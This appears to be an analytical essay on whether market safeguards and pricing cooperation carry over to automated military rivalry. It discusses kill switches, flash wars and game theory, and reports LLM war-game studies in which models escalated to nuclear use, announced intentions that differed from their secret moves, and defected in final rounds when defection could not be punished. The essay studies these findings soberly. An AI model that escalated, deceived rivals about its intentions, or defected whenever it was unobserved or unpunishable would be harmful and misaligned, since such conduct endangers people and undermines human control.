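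Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said at a conference in Portugal in June that the spring's advances in AI had surprised the Bank and that it should prepare for more surprises (Breeden, 2026). Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

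Reports of the speech differ on who would operate a kill switch. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* describes market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that could halt trading, while Banking Exchange describes a tool for firms to halt their own AI. A firm's own switch works only if the firm sees the problem and wants to stop. A switch that stopped AI agents across the market would need a reliable way to tell their orders from everyone else's, and it would also remove any agents that were buying. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), Breeden did not propose specific rules.

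In its July report, the Bank found that trading firms were using the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other low-risk work. The Bank also asked whether regulators have the "intervention mechanisms" to contain the combined behaviour of many agents. BIS says Project Logos, the simulated market the Bank is helping to build, will also test interventions.

In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England judged the British financial system resilient but said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. In a survey reported by Business Quarter, 46 per cent of financial firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. Existing trading halts have therefore not yet been tested against large numbers of independent AI traders. The Bank's committee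 wants safeguards to develop as agents gain autonomy.

### What states have instead

States have tools that resemble some of these safeguards, but each lacks something an exchange provides.

| Exchange safeguard | Nearest equivalent between states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses and market-wide halts | Hotlines | Power to stop either side |
| Price bands | Notification agreements and rules of conduct | Power to block a violation in advance |
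| Kill switches | Human authorisation | A way for the rival to check |
| Exchanges' records of every order | Arms-control inspection | Speed, and access to software |
| Cancelled trades | Compensation | Power to restore what was lost |
| Margin | Money held by a third country, in rare cases | A general duty to deposit it |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets two states agree on a pause, but somebody has to use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, yet India did not publicly admit the accident for two days. The episode ended peacefully because Pakistan chose not to retaliate.

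Under a notification agreement, a state tells a rival in advance that an event that might cause alarm is harmless. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement for missile tests, but it leaves out cruise missiles, and a state cannot give advance notice of an accident. Notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who raised the alarm.

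Human authorisation is a safeguard that each state applies to its own forces. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can verify that the other's software follows this rule. Their statement also covers only nuclear weapons, and commanders facing very fast attacks may come to share Breeden's doubt that a person can approve every action.

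Inspectors can count missiles, which are large and slow to build. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Software is harder to verify, because an owner can replace an inspected program minutes after the inspectors leave.

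An exchange combines four features that these arrangements lack. Its operator is neutral, in that it does not take sides between traders. Its clock establishes who acted first, whereas governments dispute who fired first and may need weeks to trace a cyberattack. It can halt both sides at once, so neither gains by continuing. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but any of its five permanent members can veto the demand. An exchange can also reverse some losses, because a trade is a change in a record of ownership. Deaths cannot be reversed, and after one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States could only compensate the victims' families, to whom it paid $61.8 million.

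### Partial substitutes

Some of these powers matter less if both sides want to stop. Suppose two states have automated forces facing each other. Each gets 5 if both pause and 2 if neither does, and a state that pauses alone gets 0. If carrying on against a paused rival is worth 4, a state should pause when it believes the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. A shared monitoring system might provide that much confidence without any power to enforce a halt. If carrying on is worth 7, however, neither state will pause without the threat of a penalty, however good the monitoring is. If each had deposited something worth 3 with a third party and would forfeit it by carrying on, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

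Hostile governments have set up both kinds of arrangement. From 1976 to 1982, American civilians ran electronic sensors at two mountain passes in the Sinai desert and reported military movements to both Egypt and Israel, giving the two sides a neutral operator and a shared record of events. In 1981 the United States and Iran, which had broken off diplomatic relations, agreed to place $1 billion of Iranian money in an account controlled by Algeria's central bank. The account paid American claimants who won their cases before an international tribunal, and Iran had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. This worked much like margin until the 1990s, when Iran failed to refill the account. The tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its obligation but could not force it to pay.

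Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that states agree on rules for encounters between autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet ships. Rivals could also program their systems to hold fire for a fixed period after an unexplained incident. Unlike traders on an exchange, each would have to trust that the other's program contained the same delay.

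Because states cannot reverse losses, they could instead limit what programs may do without human approval. A program might be allowed to block network traffic or follow a ship, since it can stop doing either, but need a person's order to sink the ship. A government can adopt this rule without its rival's agreement, but it has less reason to do so if it expects to lose its forces before a person can respond. Even a temporary act, such as jamming a radar, may look like the start of an attack.

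## Whether market crashes are a guide to military escalation

If one state's program jammed a rival's radar, the rival's programs might respond before anyone in either government knew what had happened. Some defence analysts fear that such exchanges could grow into a "flash war", the military version of a flash crash. Their best-known example of programs driving one another to extremes comes from markets, so their argument depends heavily on how closely a military crisis resembles a falling market.

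### The argument for a flash war

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, made the argument in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and in the book *Army of None*, which has a part called "Flash War". Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, make a similar case about weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input. The argument has four premises:

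1. Rivals develop automated weapons in secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' systems will interact.
2. In a crisis, these systems react to one another faster than people can follow.
3. Neither side will slow its systems down, because it fears losing to a faster rival.
4. No authority above the two sides can halt both.

Therefore, a false alarm or a minor clash could become a war that neither government chose.

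Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of drones close to each other during a crisis. One side's software detects a flash and has a fraction of a second to classify it as a rocket or sunlight. If the software waits, its side may lose the swarm, so it fires, and the other side's software fires back. Altmann and Sauer limit this argument to rivals with similar weapons.

Comments made in 2016 by Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, have been cited as evidence of the pressure to keep up. Work said the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare, but he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider.

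Scharre contrasts automated systems with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when a new early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. According to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, the system gave the alert its highest level of confidence. Petrov distrusted the system and doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles, so he did not report an attack. The alert was false. Scharre argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

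A programmer could have written a rule to ignore attacks of five missiles or fewer, but somebody would have had to think of it in advance. Petrov worked it out on the spot. He also had some time, since ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. His good judgement does not show that people are safer in general, because people also decided to shoot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Hammond and colleagues note that reliable AI systems might avoid some of the errors that worsen human conflicts, since they could take in more information and estimate their own uncertainty better.

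### How a crisis differs from a falling market

The official investigators' account of the 2010 flash crash begins with a huge sale that people had ordered, so the closest military equivalent would be a crisis that people started and programs made worse. Writers on flash war often simplify what happened. For example, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Brown, Gould and Hamilton, calls high-frequency trading algorithms the crash's "primary drivers".

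Hammond and colleagues are more careful, and accept that the algorithms contributed to the crash without causing it. One lesson they draw is that competition pushes owners to use programs that act much faster than their human overseers, so people respond too late when something goes wrong. Another is that programs with similar strategies may all act at once. In a military crisis, similar models on both sides might mistake the same ambiguous event for an attack.

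| | Stock market | Crisis between two states |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Thousands of traders | Two governments, perhaps with allies |
| Encounters between rival programs | Millions a day | Few, outside cyberspace |
| Possible actions | Buy, sell or cancel | Many, from a private message to a nuclear attack |
| What a worsening situation attracts | Bargain hunters | Mediators, or an early attack |
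| What ends a spiral | Buyers return or the exchange halts trading | One side holds back or can no longer fight |
| Time an action takes | A fraction of a second | Seconds for some cyberattacks, minutes for missiles, days for troops |

When there are only two players, their reactions to each other can escalate with nobody else to dampen them. In April 2011, two booksellers' programs drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23.6 million. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, which would take it from $100 to $23.6 million in about 52 rounds. Nobody bought the book at that price, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

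Military responses could grow in the same way. Suppose two programs each answer every attack with one 10 per cent larger. After 50 responses from each side, the latest attack would be almost 14,000 times the size of the first, provided neither side ran out of weapons. If each response were 10 per cent smaller, the attacks would never add up to more than ten times the first, however fast the programs were. Speed is therefore most dangerous when the programs' rules make each response larger than the last.

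Secrecy makes it hard for a state to know whether its own program's rule for responding to attacks is cautious enough. A program that always responds with 10 per cent less force than it receives may face one that responds with 20 per cent more, and the force used then grows by 8 per cent with each round of two responses.

The small number of players in a military crisis is also an advantage, because each government knows that its own reply may start a war. It therefore has more reason to build restraint into its programs than a market maker had in the 2010 flash crash, when one firm could leave the market knowing that its departure alone would do little harm. A government also has more ways to show restraint than a trader does, although a rival may misread an unusual move.

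### What would replace the bargain hunters

Markets usually recover because the further a price falls, the more people can gain by buying, and their buying helps stop the fall. If a share is worth $40, a buyer gains $2 by paying $38 and $20 by paying $20. The recovery on 6 May 2010 depended on such buyers.

Nobody earns a similar profit by calming a military crisis. The closest substitute is the harm a war would do, since a more dangerous crisis gives both governments and their allies more to lose by continuing. In 2022, Pakistan played a calming role somewhat like that of a bargain hunter in a market crash when it chose not to retaliate for India's stray missile.

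But danger can also make attacking more attractive. Suppose a state would lose 60 if it attacked first, 100 if its rival did, and nothing if neither attacked. It does better to wait if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 60 per cent. Above that level it prefers to attack, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to attack too. The crisis then behaves like a market in which a falling price drives buyers away. If enough of the state's forces could survive a first attack to reduce its loss from 100 to 65, the threshold would rise to about 92 per cent.

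Forces that can survive an attack therefore help limit escalation, much as bargain hunters help limit a crash. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms of autonomous weapons to have the opposite effect. Swarms would be cheap, hard to defend against and able to attack without risking the owner's soldiers, which would reward attacking first. They might also threaten nuclear submarines and command systems. Even if such an attack were unlikely to succeed, the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

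### Caution, human control and rare encounters

Militaries have good reasons to automate cautiously. An autonomous weapon may attack its own side faster than anyone can stop it, so commanders have an incentive to keep people involved. Defensive weapons that already fire by themselves mostly do so within narrow limits, for example at incoming missiles or mortar shells. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

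But human control may mean little when time is short. Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe an AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, a strip of land along the Polish-Lithuanian border, and proposes several responses. The commander has only minutes, cannot verify the report and may simply approve one. In that case, keeping a person in charge would delay escalation but not prevent it. They suggest treaties that would make both sides' weapons pause if fighting expanded too quickly, but acknowledge that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause.

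Rival forces also meet much less often than trading programs. American shares had about 3,600 very small crashes and spikes a year in the data described earlier. If each had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a disaster, there would be an average of 36 disasters a year. Two states with one serious incident a year and the same chance of disaster per incident would average one disaster a century.

People learn little from encounters that are rare. By the rule of three, even 30 harmless incidents would not rule out a failure rate of about 10 per cent per incident. Trading firms can correct their programs after a bad day, but two military systems may fight each other for the first time in a serious crisis. Testing beforehand cannot yet make up for this lack of experience. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether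 an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

Cyber operations are the closest military parallel to trading, because programs interact constantly and can act without moving ships or troops. The essay in Defense One describes a possible escalation in which country A breaks into country B's network to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's systems, and A's defences attack B's in return. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset limits that trigger automatic retaliation against more networks. Officials who notice may want to stop, but the country that stops first is exposed to further attacks.

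The example is hypothetical, and the essay says that such retaliation was neither current nor planned American policy. The example also depends on a program tracing an attack correctly, which is extremely difficult. The program might find no target, which could prevent a spiral, or attack the wrong country, which could widen one.

### War games between language models

More direct evidence comes from war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same LLM play eight invented nations. Over 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. After each day, another LLM described the consequences.

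All five LLMs that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated early, even when the game began without a conflict, and all tended to build up their armed forces. In that peaceful scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took nuclear action, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2 per cent of their moves. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm did so in 7 per cent. Developers have since replaced all these models, and Rivera and colleagues presented the results as an illustration, not a full assessment of the risk.

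Small changes to an LLM's settings or prompt can greatly reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Making its output less random lowered the average escalation score by 48 per cent, and asking it to write down ways to reduce tension before acting lowered the score by 57 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature.

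That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. All eight nations received the same instructions, so the experiment did not show whether a cautious nation could calm an aggressive one. The game also did not measure whether nations achieved their goals. A government might drop the cautious instructions if it thought they were helping its rival.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set different and newer models against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. In each turn, each leader predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and the rival did not know this was an accident.

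By Payne's count, the models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. The count appears to cover every choice above a certain level, including threats of a much larger attack, so it may overstate actual use. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

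Pairing a model with itself had no consistent effect. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. As in markets, the danger of similar programs interacting depends on what those programs tend to do.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that both games ended immediately, so they could not show what would happen once the mistake became known.

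GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games, and its median peak on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. As with the petrol stations, restraint cannot bring a later benefit when no rounds remain. The change isn't evidence about reaction speed, because the deadline limited the number of turns rather than the time to think. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

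Jensen and colleagues asked eight LLMs to make separate decisions in 151 scenarios, rather than compete in a continuing contest. They varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Payne's games lasted roughly 16 turns on average. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, it would use them in about 28 per cent of games of that length. Payne counted nuclear use by GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent of its games. Payne's counting method and the scenarios may explain some of the gap, but an opponent that keeps escalating probably matters too. A model that seems restrained when it answers single questions may therefore be less restrained in a contest.

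The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A military that tested such a model only once could get a very misleading impression of it, and a rival would find the model hard to predict.

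Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between LLMs provide data about LLMs, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate partly because public writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Their objection is a good reason not to use the games to predict the decisions of human leaders. It matters less to the flash-war argument, which is about programs, though armed forces would probably adapt a model before relying on it, and the adapted model might behave differently.

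None of these experiments tests speed, which is a bigger problem for the flash-war argument. A turn lasted a simulated day in Rivera and colleagues' game, and Payne's models wrote long analyses before either side moved. A closer test would send both sides a steady stream of ambiguous signals, vary how quickly their programs could respond, and let people interrupt the programs.

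## Whether price cooperation is a guide to relations between hostile states

Rival shops' pricing programs can avoid undercutting each other for long periods without any agreement. If programs acting for hostile governments learned similar restraint, automation might prevent some conflicts. Whether this is realistic depends on how closely rivalry over security resembles rivalry over customers.

### The security dilemma

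Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so those states may arm in turn even if nobody wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes this problem, which petrol stations do not have. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The British often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

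The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. Suppose a state spends an extra dollar on its forces, and its rival can restore its security by spending 60 cents. If each side answers every increase in this proportion, the first dollar leads to $2.50 of spending in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.10, the build-up has no limit, just as a price fall has no limit when the feedback factor reaches 1. An advantage for the attacker also rewards striking first. In 1914 European governments believed that attackers had this advantage and raced to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defenders.

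It also matters whether rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. One side's land-based nuclear missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, so each side has a reason to respond when the other builds more. Missiles on submarines can retaliate against cities but are of little use for finding the other side's submarines, so neither side has to match the other's numbers. Jervis combines the two factors into four situations.

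| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive forces | Most dangerous; Europe before 1914 came close | Both sides can be fairly safe; true of most periods in history |
| Rivals can tell them apart | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but aggression may succeed | Safest; for example, both sides rely on submarines that the other cannot find |

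Agreements can move rivals towards safer situations. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each became safer near home and less able to attack far away. The arrangement suited both governments only until Japan set out to conquer more territory.

AI software may make offence and defence harder to tell apart. The owner of a program that finds flaws in computer networks can use it to repair their own network or break into someone else's, and a rival that learns of the program cannot see which use the owner intends.

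### Pricing, arms races and stag hunts

The table compares three games. Cooperating means keeping prices high or not arming, and defecting means cutting prices or arming. Each number is the payoff to the side in the first column.

| One side | Other side | Pricing game | Arms race | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 10 | 1 | 1 |
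| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | −10 | −10 |

The pricing game and the arms race are both prisoner's dilemmas, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. In the stag hunt, both states like mutual disarmament best and would arm only out of fear, but that fear can be enough to make them arm. With these payoffs, a state should disarm only if it thinks its rival is at least 85 per cent likely to do the same. If a state lost 1 instead of 10 by being the only one to disarm, a 50 per cent chance would be enough.

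Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's position as an island let it wait to see whether trouble abroad became a threat, but Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait.

Repetition makes cooperation possible in the arms race as it does in the pricing game. In both, the patience condition requires δ, the weight on the next period's payoff, to be at least 0.5. The condition leaves out the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects, which affects whether anyone dares to start cooperating. Suppose δ is 0.9, and the rival will either cooperate until betrayed or always defect. A seller should try cooperating if it sees at least an 11 per cent chance that the rival is the first type. A state in the arms race needs a 41 per cent chance, or 86 per cent if being exploited once would mean a loss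 of 100 instead of 10. Sellers can therefore discover cooperation through experiments that risk little, but a vulnerable state would be foolish to try them.

Governments may also fail to notice that cooperation is possible. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It concluded that building was the better choice, but as Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

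### How slow detection weakens cooperation

Suppose cheating goes unpunished for *L* periods, because the rival does not notice it or cannot respond sooner. The cheater earns π_D in each of those periods and π_N in every later one. Cooperating, which earns π_C each period, is at least as profitable if

π_C/(1 − δ) ≥ π_D(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + δᴸπ_N/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to

δᴸ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_N)

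When *L* is 1, this is the ordinary patience condition. The ratio on the right is 0.5 for both the pricing game and the arms race.

| Periods before punishment (*L*) | δᴸ when δ = 0.9 | Does cooperation hold? | Smallest δ that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.53 | Yes | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.48 | No | 0.91 |
| 17 | 0.17 | No | 0.96 |

German petrol stations respond to their rivals' prices in about an hour, so detection delays hardly affect them. Arms control violations can take much longer to detect. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but kept a large secret programme. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned its scale only after a Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

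If each period is a year, a δ of 0.9 may also be too high. A leader who expects to lose office soon might give next year's results a weight of 0.7. Cooperation then fails if cheating goes unpunished for just two years.

Jervis discusses two remedies, inspections to shorten the delay and dividing a large deal into small steps to limit the damage from any one betrayal. Two states that each promise to scrap 1,000 missiles could scrap 50 at a time and check each other's progress before continuing. A state whose rival cheated would then be 50 missiles behind instead of 1,000.

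### When one side can win for good

The patience condition assumes that a cheater will have to face its rival again. Suppose instead that one successful strike would end the rivalry, and that peace is worth 5 a year to a state and victory 12. A state that is sure of winning compares 12/(1 − δ) with 5/(1 − δ), where δ is its discount factor, and the first is larger for any δ. Patience cannot preserve peace in this case because the loser cannot punish the winner.

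Real wars are destructive, and their outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the state has an even chance of winning, gets nothing if it is defeated, and loses 8 at the start either way. War is then worth 6/(1 − δ) − 8 on average.

| δ | Value of peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 52 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 112 |

Here greater patience makes war more attractive, the opposite of its effect on petrol stations. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, reach the same conclusion in a model where war can bring a permanent advantage. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, tested it in a laboratory, where people chose between a certain payment for settling and a gamble on conflict. They tended to choose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue,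 and the difference was clearest against a one-round game.

McBride and Skaperdas suggest that hopes of lasting dominance help explain why the First World War continued after trench warfare had shown how destructive it was. But they do not argue that patience always makes war more likely. If a defeated state could still punish the winner, both peace and war might be equilibria, and we could not tell from the theory which to expect.

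In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), buying arms for deterrence also makes peace less valuable to the buyer, which creates a feedback loop between the rivals. In the example, if spending on arms reduced the value of peace from 5 a year to 4.5, war would become the better choice at a δ of about 0.81 instead of 0.875. Submarines that could survive a first strike would instead make peace more attractive. If the threat of retaliation reduced the value of victory from 12 a year to less than 10, peace would be the better choice however patient the state was.

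### Which conditions carry over

Pricing programs learn to cooperate in unusually favourable conditions, and rivalries between states share only some of them.

| Pricing programs have | Arms control | Cyber operations | Nuclear crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of cheap trials | No | Many encounters, usually cheap | No |
| Moves that rivals can see | Large weapons, but not software | Often not | Some movements of forces, but not intentions |
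| Small stakes in each round | Often, if the steps are small | Usually | No |
| Quick, measured punishment | Measured but slow | Slow, and hard to aim | Quick, but hard to limit |
| Rivals that survive | Yes | Yes | Not certain |

Arms control resembles pricing most closely when it concerns large, visible weapons. In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences prohibited it. The United States protested and pressed the Soviet government to dismantle it. The Soviets admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down. Both sides survived the dispute and the punishment stayed limited, but the admission took six years even though satellites could photograph the radar.

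Cyber operations give programs many chances to learn, but they may learn that cheating is worthwhile. In March 2020 Russian intelligence began sending corrupted updates to network software from the American company SolarWinds. A security firm discovered the intrusion in December, and the United States imposed sanctions in April 2021. A delay of 13 months would not prevent cooperation in the example above, but a weak punishment could. If sanctions reduced a state's payoff only from 3 a year to 2.9, while cheating earned it 5, the ratio would be 0.95, and a state with a δ of 0.9 would keep cheating even if punishment always followed within a year. Governments also regard some spying as normal, so rivals may not agree on what counts as cheating.

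In a nuclear crisis, retaliation can come within minutes, but the state that retaliates may destroy itself. A seller whose rival cuts its price gains at once by cutting its own, earning 10 instead of 5 in the pricing game, so its threat to retaliate is believable. If a nuclear exchange meant a loss of 1,000 for each side and backing down a loss of 10, carrying out the threat would make no sense once deterrence had failed. Jervis notes that when mutual conflict is the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down. A program that had learned to make threats in markets, where carrying them out risks little, could be disastrous in such a crisis.

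### Language models in repeated dilemmas

The best-known evidence that programs can cooperate comes from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Participants submitted programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. In each round, both programs got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none. A simple rule called Tit for Tat beat far more elaborate ones (*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, 2025). Tit for Tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move (Axelrod, 2000).

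Tit for Tat might be dangerous for states because a single mistake can start repeated retaliation. If two players using the rule are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting.

| | Mutual cooperation | Taking turns to defect | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournament | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
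| Pricing game | 15 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Arms race | 3 | −2.5 | 1 |

Two sellers lose a little from such a mistake, but two states with the payoffs in the arms-race example would do better not to cooperate at all. A more forgiving rule would avoid the endless retaliation, but a rival could exploit it more easily.

LLMs differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The prisoner's dilemma used Axelrod's payoffs, and the models were told it would last ten rounds. The models played against one another and fixed rules such as Tit for Tat. The options had neutral labels such as "J" and "F".

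| Model | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Under 3% |

For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play a game only once, and 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a repeated game.

The last round matters because nobody can punish a defection in it, which makes it resemble a strike that ends a rivalry between states. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in over half of its choices in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, so its earlier record would have been a poor guide to how it acted in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 often kept cooperating in the last round, perhaps because it valued cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso cannot rule out that it did not apply the reasoning that favours defection.

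A new version of a model can also behave differently from the one it replaces. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time, but the later GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6 per cent of the time. Google's small models became more cooperative over several generations. Two states whose programs had learned to cooperate might therefore lose that cooperation after a routine upgrade.

Cooperation also depends on conditions outside the game. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that repeated play and competition between groups helped two of three models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, keep cooperating. This is a mixed result for states, because a shared enemy may strengthen an alliance without making its members more restrained towards that enemy.

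*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) notes that the instructions heavily influence how an LLM plays. Models may also recognise a famous game from their training. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) labels the choices blue and yellow to reduce this influence, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. No model in these experiments controls anything it could lose, so the experiments reveal habits that a government would need to test under its own instructions.

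### Restraint without trial wars

Pretrained models remove one obstacle to cooperation between states, the number of trials needed to learn it. A Q-learning program needs more trials than the number of wars any government could fight. LLMs learn to keep prices high much sooner, and in Affonso's experiments Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round. The training data of LLMs includes accounts of past crises and the theory of deterrence, so they might predict the harm from escalation without experiencing it.

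States also have an advantage over sellers because they can negotiate openly. Competing shops cannot legally agree on prices, so their programs have to infer what a rival will tolerate. Governments can write down what counts as a violation and how they will respond, and they can reassure each other during a crisis. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told Kennedy that the Soviet government understood it could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis interprets this as an attempt to remove any reason for an American first strike.

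But restraint from the start is useful only if it lasts against an aggressive rival. Gemini sellers that held their prices high earned less than the DeepSeek sellers that undercut them, and a state whose program was equally passive could lose territory. A government that feared this might retrain its program to retaliate harder. LLMs have also escalated often in war games, which suggests that training on accounts of past crises does not by itself make a model cautious. The case for learned restraint is therefore strongest in limited disputes, where a government can survive being wrong about its rival and has time to correct its program.

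Price cooperation costs customers money, whereas restraint between hostile states usually benefits their neighbours and taxpayers, so other governments have good reason to support it with inspectors or shared monitoring. Information about a rival's moves may help petrol stations overcharge drivers, but it can also help two armies avoid a war. Cooperation between hostile states can still harm outsiders, as it did in August 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union agreed not to attack each other and secretly divided Poland and other parts of eastern Europe between them.
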